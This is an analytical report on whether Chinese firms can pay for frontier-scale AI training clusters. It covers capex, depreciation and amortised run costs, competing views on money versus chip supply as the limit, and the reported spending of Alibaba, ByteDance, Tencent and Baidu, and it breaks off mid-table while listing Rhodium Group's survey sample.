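# Capital available to Chinese firms for frontier-scale AI training clusters

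## What a training run costs and how it is paid for

A training run produces a large AI model through weeks or months of continuous work on a training cluster, a group of AI chips connected to work together. The biggest clusters cost billions of dollars. In China the possible buyers are hyperscalers such as Alibaba and Tencent, which run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers; independent model developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu, whose main business is building models and which have no large cash-earning platform behind them; and the state, through its funds and subsidies. Whether they could pay by 2030 for single runs costing billions of dollars each depends first on whether "cost" means the cost of the run or of the cluster, which is typically ten or more times as high.

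### Where the money shows up in the accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. It excludes running costs such as wages and electricity. Because a server works for years, accountants spread its price over its useful life and deduct a share from profit each year. This yearly share is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses. If the company assumes an eight-year life instead, the yearly expense halves, although the chip and its price are the same.

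However, the company spends the cash at the start. Free cash flow, which is cash earned from operations minus capital expenditure, reflects this, so a company can report a healthy profit and negative free cash flow in the same quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, made a profit of 65.1 billion yuan ($9.7 billion), according to its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), but its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan ($10.3 billion). Operations brought in 2.6 billion yuan, while Tencent paid 65.1 billion for capital expenditure, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion for leases, according to TMTPost's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026).

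The 2.6 billion is low for a company with quarterly revenue of 207 billion, mostly because Tencent had paid large sums in advance for computing and counts those prepayments within operating cash flow. Without them, free cash flow would have been plus 16.9 billion yuan, which puts the prepayments at about 86 billion ($12.8 billion), more than the capex payments. The previous quarter had the same pattern on a smaller scale. Tencent (2026) reported free cash flow of minus 13.8 billion yuan, or plus 37.6 billion without the prepayments. Buyers normally book payments for machines they will own as capex, so counting the prepayments in operating cash flow suggests that much of this money went on capacity Tencent will rent.

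Even capex can be counted in more than one way. Tencent's headline capex for the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, but it paid 65.1 billion in cash, presumably because equipment can arrive in one quarter and be paid for in the next. The company's definition also includes office campuses, land-use rights and intellectual property, so the total is an upper limit on the AI hardware spending recorded as capex. American figures have similar problems. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expected five hyperscalers to spend more than $690 billion of cash capex in their 2026 fiscal years, but put guidance for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion with finance leases and prepayments included. The periods differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much those items add.

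Under a finance lease, a lessor buys equipment and the user pays for it over most of the equipment's life, much like a loan. Payments under an ordinary cloud contract are a running cost. Neither arrangement requires a large payment from the user in the first year. A company that rents its computing therefore reports less capital expenditure than one that buys the same machines, unless it chooses to count its finance leases. The purchase appears in the accounts of the machines' owner.

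### The price of a cluster and the cost of one run

When a run ends, the cluster is still there, a few months older, and can start on something else. The amortised run cost is the share of the cluster's purchase price that one run uses up, plus the power and operation it needs. For the hardware part:

**hardware cost of a run = cluster price × share of the cluster used × (length of run ÷ useful life of the hardware)**

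If a training run occupies a whole cluster for four months and the hardware lasts four years, the run uses up one twelfth of the cluster's price. At that rate, a $1 billion run needs a cluster costing about $12 billion, and a $5 billion run needs one costing about $60 billion.

A multi-billion-dollar training run requires far more capital than a multi-billion-dollar cluster. A company that buys a $3 billion cluster can use it for a four-month run worth $250 million, but for a $3 billion run it would need to buy a $36 billion cluster or use another company's.

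The owner also has to find uses for the cluster in the other forty-four months of its life. A $60 billion cluster with a four-year life loses $15 billion of value a year. One $5 billion run accounts for a third of that, and the remaining $10 billion has to be covered by experiments, further runs, serving finished models to users, or renting chips to outsiders. If the machines sit idle between runs, the formula understates the run's cost, because no other work shares the depreciation.

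Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found an even wider gap for OpenAI's GPT-4: about $800 million to buy the hardware, against about $40 million for the run. They put purchase costs in general at one to two orders of magnitude above amortised ones. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the server 29%, the network joining the servers 17% and energy 9%. Energy therefore adds roughly a tenth to the hardware cost, bringing the $1 billion run above to about $1.1 billion, excluding technicians' pay.

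Their method leaves out buildings and the interest on borrowed money. Buildings are a large omission for someone raising capital, since the law firm Cleary Gottlieb puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of a data centre's total capital cost. This infrastructure wears out slowly. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), gives a life of about 20 years for buildings and 25 or more for power systems. If a third of the total price goes into things that last 20 years, a four-month run uses up a smaller fraction of the whole, and a $1 billion run needs about $16 billion of assets instead of $12 billion. A developer that moves into an existing hall avoids that part of the cost.

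Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run alone. Press reports compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, indicate that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. This other work therefore takes up some of the months when the cluster is not doing the final run.

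### How long the hardware lasts

The four-year life in the example is a contested assumption. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, describes how the big American cloud companies moved from server lives of three or four years to five or six. But in early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta went up to five and a half in the same reporting season. Cooper does not regard this as proof that either company is wrong, because accounting rules define useful life as the period for which a particular company expects to use the asset.

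The investor Michael Burry thinks AI chips are replaced every two to three years, according to the National Law Review, which compares this with the four to six years that the chipmaker Nvidia says its customers use. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument that a chip's useful life ends when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it, even if it still works.

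Physical failure is a weak reason to assume that GPUs have short lives. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips nine years after the model's launch, though the typical card will have served for less time because it was bought after launch. Zeoli also cites a university cluster whose operators replaced well under 1% of their cards a year. Rents are better evidence because customers are paying them. Lee and Greenbaum report that older Nvidia chips still rent at prices that imply lives of five to six years or more, but they add that the present shortage could explain this. All of this evidence comes from outside China. A company that had trouble buying the next generation of chips would have good reason to keep its old ones longer.

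The table applies the formula to the range in dispute. It covers hardware only and assumes that the run takes up the whole cluster.

| Useful life | Four-month run on a $12bn cluster | Nine-month run on a $12bn cluster | Cluster needed for a $5bn, four-month run | Cluster needed for a $5bn, nine-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.3bn | $3.0bn | $45bn | $20bn |
| 4 years | $1.0bn | $2.3bn | $60bn | $27bn |
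| 5 years | $0.8bn | $1.8bn | $75bn | $33bn |
| 6 years | $0.7bn | $1.5bn | $90bn | $40bn |

A shorter hardware life doesn't help the buyer, although the right-hand side seems to show that it reduces the capital needed. The $45 billion cluster has fewer chips than the $60 billion one and does less computing in the same four months. Its run costs as much only because its hardware loses value faster. For a cluster of a given size, the owner must raise the same sum at the start whatever hardware life the accountants choose, but a shorter life means raising it again sooner.

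Dividing a cluster's cost equally across years is also a simplification. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If so, the same computing power costs about a third less to buy new after a year, and the old chips should lose a similar share of their value. Cottier and colleagues also priced training runs by the value the chips lost, but used a somewhat slower decline. At the 49% rate, the first four-month run on a new $12 billion cluster costs about $1.5 billion, and an identical run on the same cluster two years later costs about $0.7 billion. Developers at the frontier tend to want the newest chips, so they use them when they are losing the most value.

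### How long a run takes

Developers can also vary how long a training run lasts. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs stop making sense beyond a certain length, with a central estimate of 8.6 months and a range of about 6 to 14. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts later with better ones can overtake a run that began too early. If the trend continues, the leading models will reach this limit around 2027.

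A developer short of capital can train on a smaller cluster by running it for longer. The same amount of computing takes four ninths as many chips if the run lasts nine months instead of four. The cluster then costs $27 billion instead of $60 billion, while the cost of the run stays at $5 billion (the four-year row of the table). But the model arrives five months later, and the cluster is occupied for longer, leaving less time for other work. Beyond about nine months, extending the run becomes less worthwhile, and a bigger run needs more chips, in one cluster or several.

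### Buying or renting the cluster

A developer can rent a cluster instead of buying one. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on public cloud prices were on average about twice as high as those based on owning the hardware, though large customers usually negotiate lower rates. On that basis, four months on the $12 billion cluster might cost a tenant up to $2 billion. The tenant would pay more per chip-hour than an owner but would need only a sixth of the money required to buy the cluster.

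The owner still has to recover the other $10 billion, having put up the full $12 billion before the tenant arrived, and will hold the machines for forty-four months after the tenant leaves. Such an owner will want a long contract, money in advance or a guarantee. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) describes an American case. Meta has agreed to lease data-centre buildings from 2029 for an initial four years, at about $12.3 billion, with options to stay for up to twenty. To make such a short lease acceptable, Meta also guaranteed the buildings' value. It will pay the difference if it leaves and they are worth less than an agreed threshold, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Meta has recorded no liability for this guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. At the end of 2025, the five largest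 American hyperscalers had $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun and so were not on their balance sheets.

Renting also gives a developer less flexibility. Moody's points out that a company cannot sell a leased data centre or borrow against it. A small developer may also be renting from a competitor that has its own models to train on the same chips. For a country's developers as a whole, renting does not reduce the capital required, which must still come from a cloud company, a data-centre operator, a leasing firm or a government, at home or abroad. A $5 billion run can go ahead only if one of them has already paid for roughly $60 billion of hardware.

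## Four views of what limits Chinese spending

China's AI build-out is only 15% to 20% of the size of America's, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* (Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, September 2026). Analysts disagree about why. Some think Chinese companies are running short of funding, while others think they would spend more if they could get the chips. A third group considers the lower spending sensible, and a fourth expects the state to pay for whatever the companies can't.

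### Money as the limit in the long run

Most of the debate about Chinese AI concerns American controls on chip exports. Wright told the New York Times in November 2026 that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026).

He first argues that the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu pay for AI out of older businesses, such as online shopping and advertising, that depend on Chinese households, whose consumption is slowing. AI earns little so far. Rhodium expects the revenue of Chinese AI labs to cover less than 8% of this year's capital expenditure at the companies it surveyed. The rest has to come from the older businesses, lenders or shareholders.

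American hyperscalers have a similar gap and have filled much of it by selling long-term bonds. Chinese companies have instead relied on bank loans and new shares, which they can sell on good terms only while investors are keen. Investors have become less keen, and Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43% between late July and late November. Rhodium doesn't expect the state to rescue the model developers, because it thinks that even if the state invested more aggressively, the money would go mainly to chips.

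Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the New York Times that the companies seem to be on "a treadmill that's speeding up". AI chips lose value quickly, so a company that pauses to earn back the cost of one cluster falls behind rivals with newer machines. Keeping up requires a larger sum for each new cluster.

Tian and Wright blame the chip shortage for the fall in Tencent's capital expenditure during 2025, so their forecast is mainly about what happens once chips are easier to get. They also report that Chinese companies have hardly used the bond market for AI. That may be a sign of weakness, but it also means the companies still have a large source of money to draw on.

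### Two remarks by DeepSeek's founder

Stan's article also quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the model developer DeepSeek: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." But Liang also made the best-known statement of the view opposite to Wright's, which makes the quote awkward evidence for Wright. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet An Yong, in an interview that MR Online later translated, that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not money.

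DeepSeek was then a small company funded by Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, with no outside investors. Its V2 model had just set off a price war among Chinese developers. Its training runs were cheap. For V3, released at the end of 2024, DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the purchase of the cluster, but a successful hedge fund could plainly afford more runs of that size.

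The 2026 remark comes from an online meeting in May with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript leaked in July. 虎嗅网, a Chinese business site, published the text with a warning that software had transcribed it, that figures might be wrong and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. An institutional investor in the round did confirm the meeting and its content, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026).

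Liang was talking about models as large as the world's biggest, which he estimates activate about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each piece of text they process. The largest Chinese models activate a few tens of billions, and the more parameters a model activates, the more computing it needs. Liang said that DeepSeek could not train a model of that size even if it spent all 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from the funding round, and could not afford to run one even if it had the hardware. Training alone would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s, leaving nothing for research.

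Liang's arithmetic is unclear. Chips make up about half the cost of the hardware, so at $40,000 each, the price in Rajgopal's depreciation example, 50,000 chips and the equipment around them would cost about $4 billion, which the funding round would cover. But Nvidia's GB300 combines two AI chips with an ordinary processor, so if Liang was counting whole units, the cost doubles to about $8 billion and his statement makes sense. He may also have been thinking of the high prices that Chinese buyers face.

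In either case, Liang was describing the price of a cluster. DeepSeek builds its own clusters, but a four-month run on an $8 billion cluster with a four-year life would use up only about $670 million of its value. His remark therefore does not show whether a Chinese developer could pay for such a run on rented machines. Renting has since become harder because the remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires American licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

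His other remarks at the meeting fit the 2024 interview quite well. *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a long selection of them published by 腾讯科技, the technology news arm of DeepSeek investor Tencent, reports him saying that the company was certainly not short of money but had trouble spending it because it could not find enough chips at a reasonable price. He said the purchasing department would have done extremely well if DeepSeek managed to spend 20 billion yuan ($3.0 billion) in 2026. He valued the funding round partly because it gave employees valuable share options, which made them less likely to leave.

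Liang's apparent change of view between 2024 and 2026 at least partly reflects how much the largest models had grown. DeepSeek still had trouble buying chips, but the money it couldn't easily spend was now also too little to match those models. Liang said Chinese developers were behind American ones both because they could not buy the chips and because they had much less capital.

DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July, partly because the leak had annoyed Liang, according to Fortune's (2026) sources. 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026) reported that by September the round was close to completion at about 50 billion yuan, which would bring the total to roughly 100 billion ($15 billion) within a few months, and that DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. Liang had by then told investors that he planned a model with 8 trillion parameters, five times as many as DeepSeek's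 V4-Pro. V4-Pro activates about 3% of its parameters at a time. At the same ratio, the new model would activate about 245 billion, less than a third of the 800 billion that he had called unaffordable. The New York Times quoted that remark in November, but Liang had made it before DeepSeek doubled its funding target.

### Chips first, money after

If chip supply is the limit, companies will raise money when there are chips to buy, and low spending is weak evidence of how much they could raise. For example, according to a news report quoted on the forum Hacker News, DeepSeek's Liang told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips and that the company had received 16,000, or 8% of that. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

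Researchers at large companies describe a similar problem. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu of Tencent says the main bottlenecks are software and production capacity, above all the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. He considers electricity and infrastructure Chinese strengths.

Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months. Equipment that does so and works for at least three years is easy to finance from profits, loans or new shares. If many Chinese companies could earn such returns, they would run short of machines to buy long before they ran short of money.

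Chinese firms probably can't rely on the ten-month payback to fund training clusters. According to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), Liang said that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have costs several times higher than DeepSeek's because they lack its optimisations. He also said that customers barely change how much they use when the price changes, and that demand, not computing power, will ultimately limit sales to businesses. In that case, a company with twice as many machines would not earn twice as much, and payback would take longer than ten months as supply caught up with demand. The returns also come from serving finished models, so a training run earns nothing until the model is ready. Until then, its owner has to pay for the cluster with other income or with money from investors who hope for later returns.

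Actual spending fits this view so far. Rhodium found that Chinese capital expenditure on AI sped up in 2026, as domestic factories made more chips and Nvidia's H200, a generation older than the GB300, became easier to buy. But interest in AI also grew over the same period, which would have increased spending anyway.

### Spending less on purpose

Xiong Wei, who covers Chinese internet companies at UBS Securities, made the case for restraint in December 2025. Xiong estimated the leading companies' capital expenditure for that year at about 400 billion yuan ($60 billion), a tenth of what their American peers spent, and judged that the two groups' models performed similarly. The big Chinese cloud companies were spending 10% of their revenue and half of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure, compared with 27% and 71% at the American ones, according to *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending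 in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025).

Xiong also saw no circular financing in China. In circular financing, a company invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the company's products. The usual example is Nvidia's 2025 agreement to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its sales and its investment. According to Xiong, Chinese developers avoided this risk by drawing on their parent companies' cash flow.

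The claim about cash has become harder to support. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu turned negative in the first half of 2026, and DeepSeek went from relying on its founder's hedge fund to raising billions of dollars from outside investors. The comparison of performance is also disputable. According to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026), Liang puts China 6 to 18 months behind the US and blames a lack of computing power. At another point in the meeting, he spoke of being one to two years behind with a twentieth of America's computing power.

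Being behind saves money. At the current rate of chip improvement, a developer that waits two years pays less than half as much for the same computing, provided it can buy the newer chips. It can also learn from what the leaders have published. Some of the savings that Xiong admires therefore come from being behind, and a company that wanted to catch up would lose them.

Another argument for the same conclusion, associated with the credit-rating agency Moody's, is that data centres cost less to build in China, so a given sum goes further there. But infrastructure makes up at most about half of a data centre's cost, so halving its price would save at most about a quarter of the total. A tenfold difference in spending must therefore have mainly other causes.

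In *The AI Financial Fault Line* (2026), Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, focuses more on what happens when the boom ends. American companies depend on private investors and, increasingly, on their own suppliers. Nvidia, for instance, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. If demand disappoints, the losses could spread from the data centre to Nvidia and its shareholders, and investors may insist on immediate cuts. Cytera argues that China could keep going because the state can refinance weak projects and steer orders to domestic suppliers, but this would lead to duplicated projects and more debt for heavily indebted local governments.

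Xiong and Cytera both think Chinese AI finance could be sturdier than American AI finance, but their reasons are hard to combine. Xiong's reason is that companies pay out of their own earnings, while Cytera's is that public money backs them. Where earnings no longer cover spending, as at the three hyperscalers by mid-2026, the argument depends mostly on public backing.

A company that spends little because it sees no good return may have plenty of unused borrowing power. Its current budget would then understate what it could raise for a very large cluster that it expected to be profitable.

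### What the state could add

Some commentators think China is being too cautious. A 2026 commentary in Caixin Global, a business publication, argues that AI creates far more value than its developers can collect, because the benefits spread through the economy while competition keeps developers' profits down. Private companies therefore invest less than would be best for society. In America, an overexcited stock market makes up the difference. China has no such market at present, according to the commentary, so it should use state finance and bank credit to build computing centres, and accept some waste to avoid falling behind for good.

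Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, compares AI in China with the country's solar-panel and electric-vehicle industries, where state capital produced too many companies, a price war and, eventually, strong exporters. About 500 electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, attracted by subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained production licences. About 400 of them closed after the government began to withdraw the subsidies in 2020 and competition intensified. The survivors had learned to produce at very low cost, and in 2025 BYD sold roughly 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang sees the same pattern in AI, citing state-backed guidance funds that draw private money into favoured fields, at least 130 large language models by mid-2023 and price cuts of more than 90%.

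Wang goes further and writes that the supply of funding "is not the binding constraint" on Chinese AI companies, and that customers abroad matter more because the home market has too much capacity. The claim about funding is part of a discussion of American limits on investment in Chinese technology companies. Wang's evidence is mostly about young companies of many kinds, from robot makers to model developers, so it could be true that hundreds of start-ups have plenty of money even if no company has $60 billion for one cluster.

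The electric-vehicle policy worked by spreading money widely and letting winners emerge through competition, whereas a large training cluster needs a great deal of money in one place. Chinese AI funding is already dispersed. Liang complained to investors that America has perhaps three companies building foundation models while China has far too many, each with a small share of the resources. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the rush of new models a significant waste of computing power. Existing data centres have unused capacity, but it is scattered across several provinces and doesn't amount to a frontier cluster. According to Wang, many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

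Time is another difficulty. Electric-vehicle ventures began to multiply in 2015, and BYD passed Tesla ten years later. The rush into language models began in 2023, so a similar schedule would produce the strong survivors in about 2033. The state could move faster by choosing one or two developers and financing them directly, but that would differ from the policy that built the car industry.

The Chinese government has been slow to fund DeepSeek, at least. Explaining to investors why the company must eventually make money, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "The government won't give me a single cent" (Momentum Works' translation). The national AI fund did invest 1 billion yuan ($150 million), about 2% of the funding round, and Liang himself invested twenty times as much.

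A carmaker with money could also buy most of what it needed, but public money can't buy chips that foreign governments refuse to license or that domestic factories can't make. It can pay for more factories, and Rhodium expects it to go there, but those take years to affect the size of a training cluster.

### Where the views meet and what divides them

Several of these positions can be true together. Liang's account of his purchasing department covers a single year, and Wright's forecast covers the long run, so chips may be the tighter limit in 2026 and money a few years later. State investment in chip factories could hasten that change. If it succeeds, companies will have far more hardware to buy and far larger bills, and Wright expects money to run short at that point.

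It is also difficult to tell from outside whether a company is being careful or can't find chips, because in both cases it spends a modest share of its cash flow. Xiong's ratios for 2025 would look much the same either way. The real conflicts are over state finance and whether low spending is an advantage, as Xiong treats it, or a danger, as the Caixin commentary does. Rhodium doubts that the state would finance frontier developers on the scale hoped for by those who believe in the solar and car precedents.

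Wright's view holds only if the companies' cash and credit run short before AI revenue grows enough to pay for the machines. If AI became profitable or investors kept buying the companies' bonds, the problem would be postponed, perhaps past 2030. State equity or cheap credit would help a developer pay for a cluster, whereas state funding for chip factories increases the supply of hardware but leaves the developer to find the money to buy it.

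The argument that restraint limits Chinese spending depends on a given sum buying a lot of computing in China. Cheap buildings and electricity support it, but expensive or weak chips count against it. By Liang's figures, four Huawei 950s do the work of one GB300.

The most direct test of whether money already limits spending is how companies respond to chip supply. If they place larger orders whenever more chips become available, they already had the money. If usable chips are available at reasonable prices and companies with work for them still can't place orders, money has become the limit.

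## What Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others have announced and spent

Chinese technology companies have announced or discussed AI budgets worth tens of billions of dollars a year, but only part of that money appears in published accounts. Alibaba and Tencent report their capital expenditure every quarter. These figures are unaudited, though Tencent's auditor reviewed its latest ones, which is a lighter check than an audit. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and may be the biggest spender, publishes no accounts, so outsiders know its budget only from press reports that rely on unnamed sources and are less reliable than the other two companies' figures.

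### Alibaba

In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, more than its capital expenditure of the previous ten years combined, according to 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*. Nine months later its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the plan now seemed a bit conservative, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies* reported. Alibaba has since said it will spend far more than 380 billion yuan over the next three to five years, according to 王. He gives no new total, and the deadline can move by two years, so it would be hard to hold the company to this pledge.

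In September 2026 Alibaba also set a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026). Wu said in November that the company might lower the target.

Alibaba's accounts show that its original plan is ahead of schedule. It invested 126 billion yuan ($18.8 billion) in the financial year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin. In the June quarter it spent 67.7 billion yuan ($10.1 billion), 75% more than a year earlier, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). In the September quarter it spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60%, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

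Together these come to about 244 billion yuan ($36 billion) in six quarters. If the three years began in April 2025, Alibaba has spent 64% of the 380 billion yuan in half the time. To stay within that total, it would have to cut its spending to about 23 billion yuan a quarter, less than half the latest quarter's figure. At the average pace of the last two quarters, it would spend the rest by about May 2027, almost a year early.

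The drop from 67.7 to 50.5 billion is weak evidence of a slowdown. Wu told analysts in August that suppliers deliver hardware in cycles, so spending varies from quarter to quarter, according to JRJ's *阿里集团CEO吴泳铭：到6月季度末 AI基建投入资金已达1900亿 CapEx预计三年之内回本* (2026). He said 190 billion yuan had been invested by the end of June and that progress was in line with expectations.

Part of the growth in capital expenditure since 2025 reflects higher prices rather than more machines. Alibaba attributed the increase in the June quarter to procurement cycles, more expensive chip components and additional CPUs (general-purpose processors). It expects customers to need the CPUs for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

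### ByteDance

ByteDance's reported 2026 budget nearly tripled between December 2025 and May 2026. The Financial Times initially reported a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan ($24 billion), including about 85 billion ($12.7 billion) for AI processors, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025). According to the same report, ByteDance had spent about 150 billion yuan in 2025, and its 2026 budget could rise considerably if it got access to more advanced chips. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* cites an estimate of 80 billion yuan for 2024.

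*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported on 9 May that ByteDance's planned capital expenditure for the year had grown to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips. The article also reported that ByteDance had set aside a larger share of the budget for Chinese AI chips.

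Eighteen days later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) in 2026 and would pay for much of it out of its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. The two May reports are compatible, since "more than 200 billion" yuan is a minimum and "as much as $70 billion" is a maximum. But the figures differ by about 270 billion yuan, which is more than Alibaba spent in the six quarters to September.

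Bloomberg described $70 billion as more than double the 2025 figure, but it is more than triple 150 billion yuan. Bloomberg's sources may have had a higher 2025 figure in mind, or a wider definition of capital spending that includes items the Financial Times's sources left out.

In August ByteDance was still only considering the $70 billion, according to Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), a Chinese summary of another Bloomberg report. The company had also discussed spending $100 billion (670 billion yuan) in 2027 if the economy and business environment stayed favourable. Its spokesperson did not comment. More than seven months of 2026 had already passed, so ByteDance would have had to spend unusually heavily in the remaining months to reach $70 billion, unless it was already spending at that rate.

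Some of ByteDance's money is for projects abroad. The Decoder mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project costs more than ByteDance reportedly spent in 2025, so the company presumably intends to spread the spending over several years. Advanced American chips in such data centres may now need licences under the remote-access rule, which took effect after the reports of $70 billion and $100 billion.

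A ByteDance investor quoted by Pandaily thinks being private gives the company more freedom than Alibaba or Tencent to make aggressive long-term investments. It also means ByteDance does not have to disclose when it drops a plan. The minimum for its planned 2026 spending, about 200 billion yuan, is fairly well sourced, but ByteDance may never have approved the maximum. There is no figure for what it has actually spent.

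### Tencent

Tencent reported capital expenditure of 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion) in the June quarter and 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the September quarter, an increase of 54%. The amount it paid in cash rose by 10%, from 59.3 billion to 65.1 billion yuan. Some reports give the cash figure for the September quarter, which is not comparable with the 52.8 billion yuan reported for the June quarter.

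The two measures differ because Tencent typically has 60 days to pay its server suppliers, according to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. Cash payments are better for comparing Tencent with Alibaba, because Alibaba's published capex is very close to the cash it pays out. By that measure, Alibaba spent more in the June quarter (67.7 billion against Tencent's 59.3 billion), and Tencent spent more in the September quarter (65.1 billion against Alibaba's 50.5 billion).

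The increase over 2025 looks large partly because spending that year was low. Tencent spent 13.0 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025, so the latest figure is a rise of 527%. Spending over the first nine months rose by a smaller percentage, from 59.6 billion to 166.2 billion yuan ($24.8 billion), according to Tencent. If Tencent spends as much in the December quarter as in the September quarter, its total for 2026 will be about 248 billion yuan ($37 billion).

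Tencent's prepayments for computing, about 137 billion yuan ($20 billion) over the June and September quarters, come on top of this. The company expects spending to stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Its president, Martin Lau, said equipment prices would remain high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. He also expects Tencent to be able to use the finished infrastructure in 2028, which should improve its financial results.

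### Baidu, Huawei and the telecom operators

Baidu, the search company, spends much less than the other hyperscalers. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was probably between 20 and 30 billion yuan ($3.0 billion to $4.5 billion), based on Rhodium Group's survey, which gives a total of 208 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Tencent reported capex of 84.7 billion for those six months, and Alibaba reported 67.7 billion for the June quarter alone, which leaves about 56 billion for Alibaba's March quarter and Baidu's half-year. Alibaba spent about 56 billion in the six months to March, and if half of that fell in the March quarter, Baidu's share is about 28 billion. The estimate falls to about 21 billion if Rhodium used Tencent's cash payments for the June quarter rather than its reported capex, as the survey's text suggests.

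Baidu rents out much of its equipment. In the September quarter its revenue from AI cloud infrastructure was 8.2 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), up 94% from a year earlier, and revenue from renting out AI chips rose by 191%, according to ifeng's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). Baidu's three largest chip-rental customers renewed in 2026 for several years, according to Caixin's *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a sponsored article. One of the new contracts is six times as long as the one it replaced. Long contracts make it easier for Baidu to justify buying more machines, but they also commit those machines to other companies' work.

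Huawei is both a supplier and a buyer. It designs the AI chips that many Chinese developers use in place of Nvidia's, and it also runs a cloud business. It is not publicly listed. The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are listed companies under state control. They sell cloud computing, but they also build and maintain mobile and broadband networks, so their total capital expenditure is a poor guide to what they spend on AI. Rhodium's survey includes all four companies, and breaking down its totals gives a rough idea of their spending.

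### What Rhodium's totals cover

Rhodium Group expects Chinese capital expenditure on AI infrastructure to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and by another 39% in 2027. It gives the 2027 total as over 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion), though both the growth rate and the dollar amount imply almost 1.3 trillion yuan.

The report describes its sample as 13 listed Chinese firms of four types:

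| Type | Companies surveyed |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu |
| Huawei and telecoms | Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Model developers | Zhipu, MiniMax |
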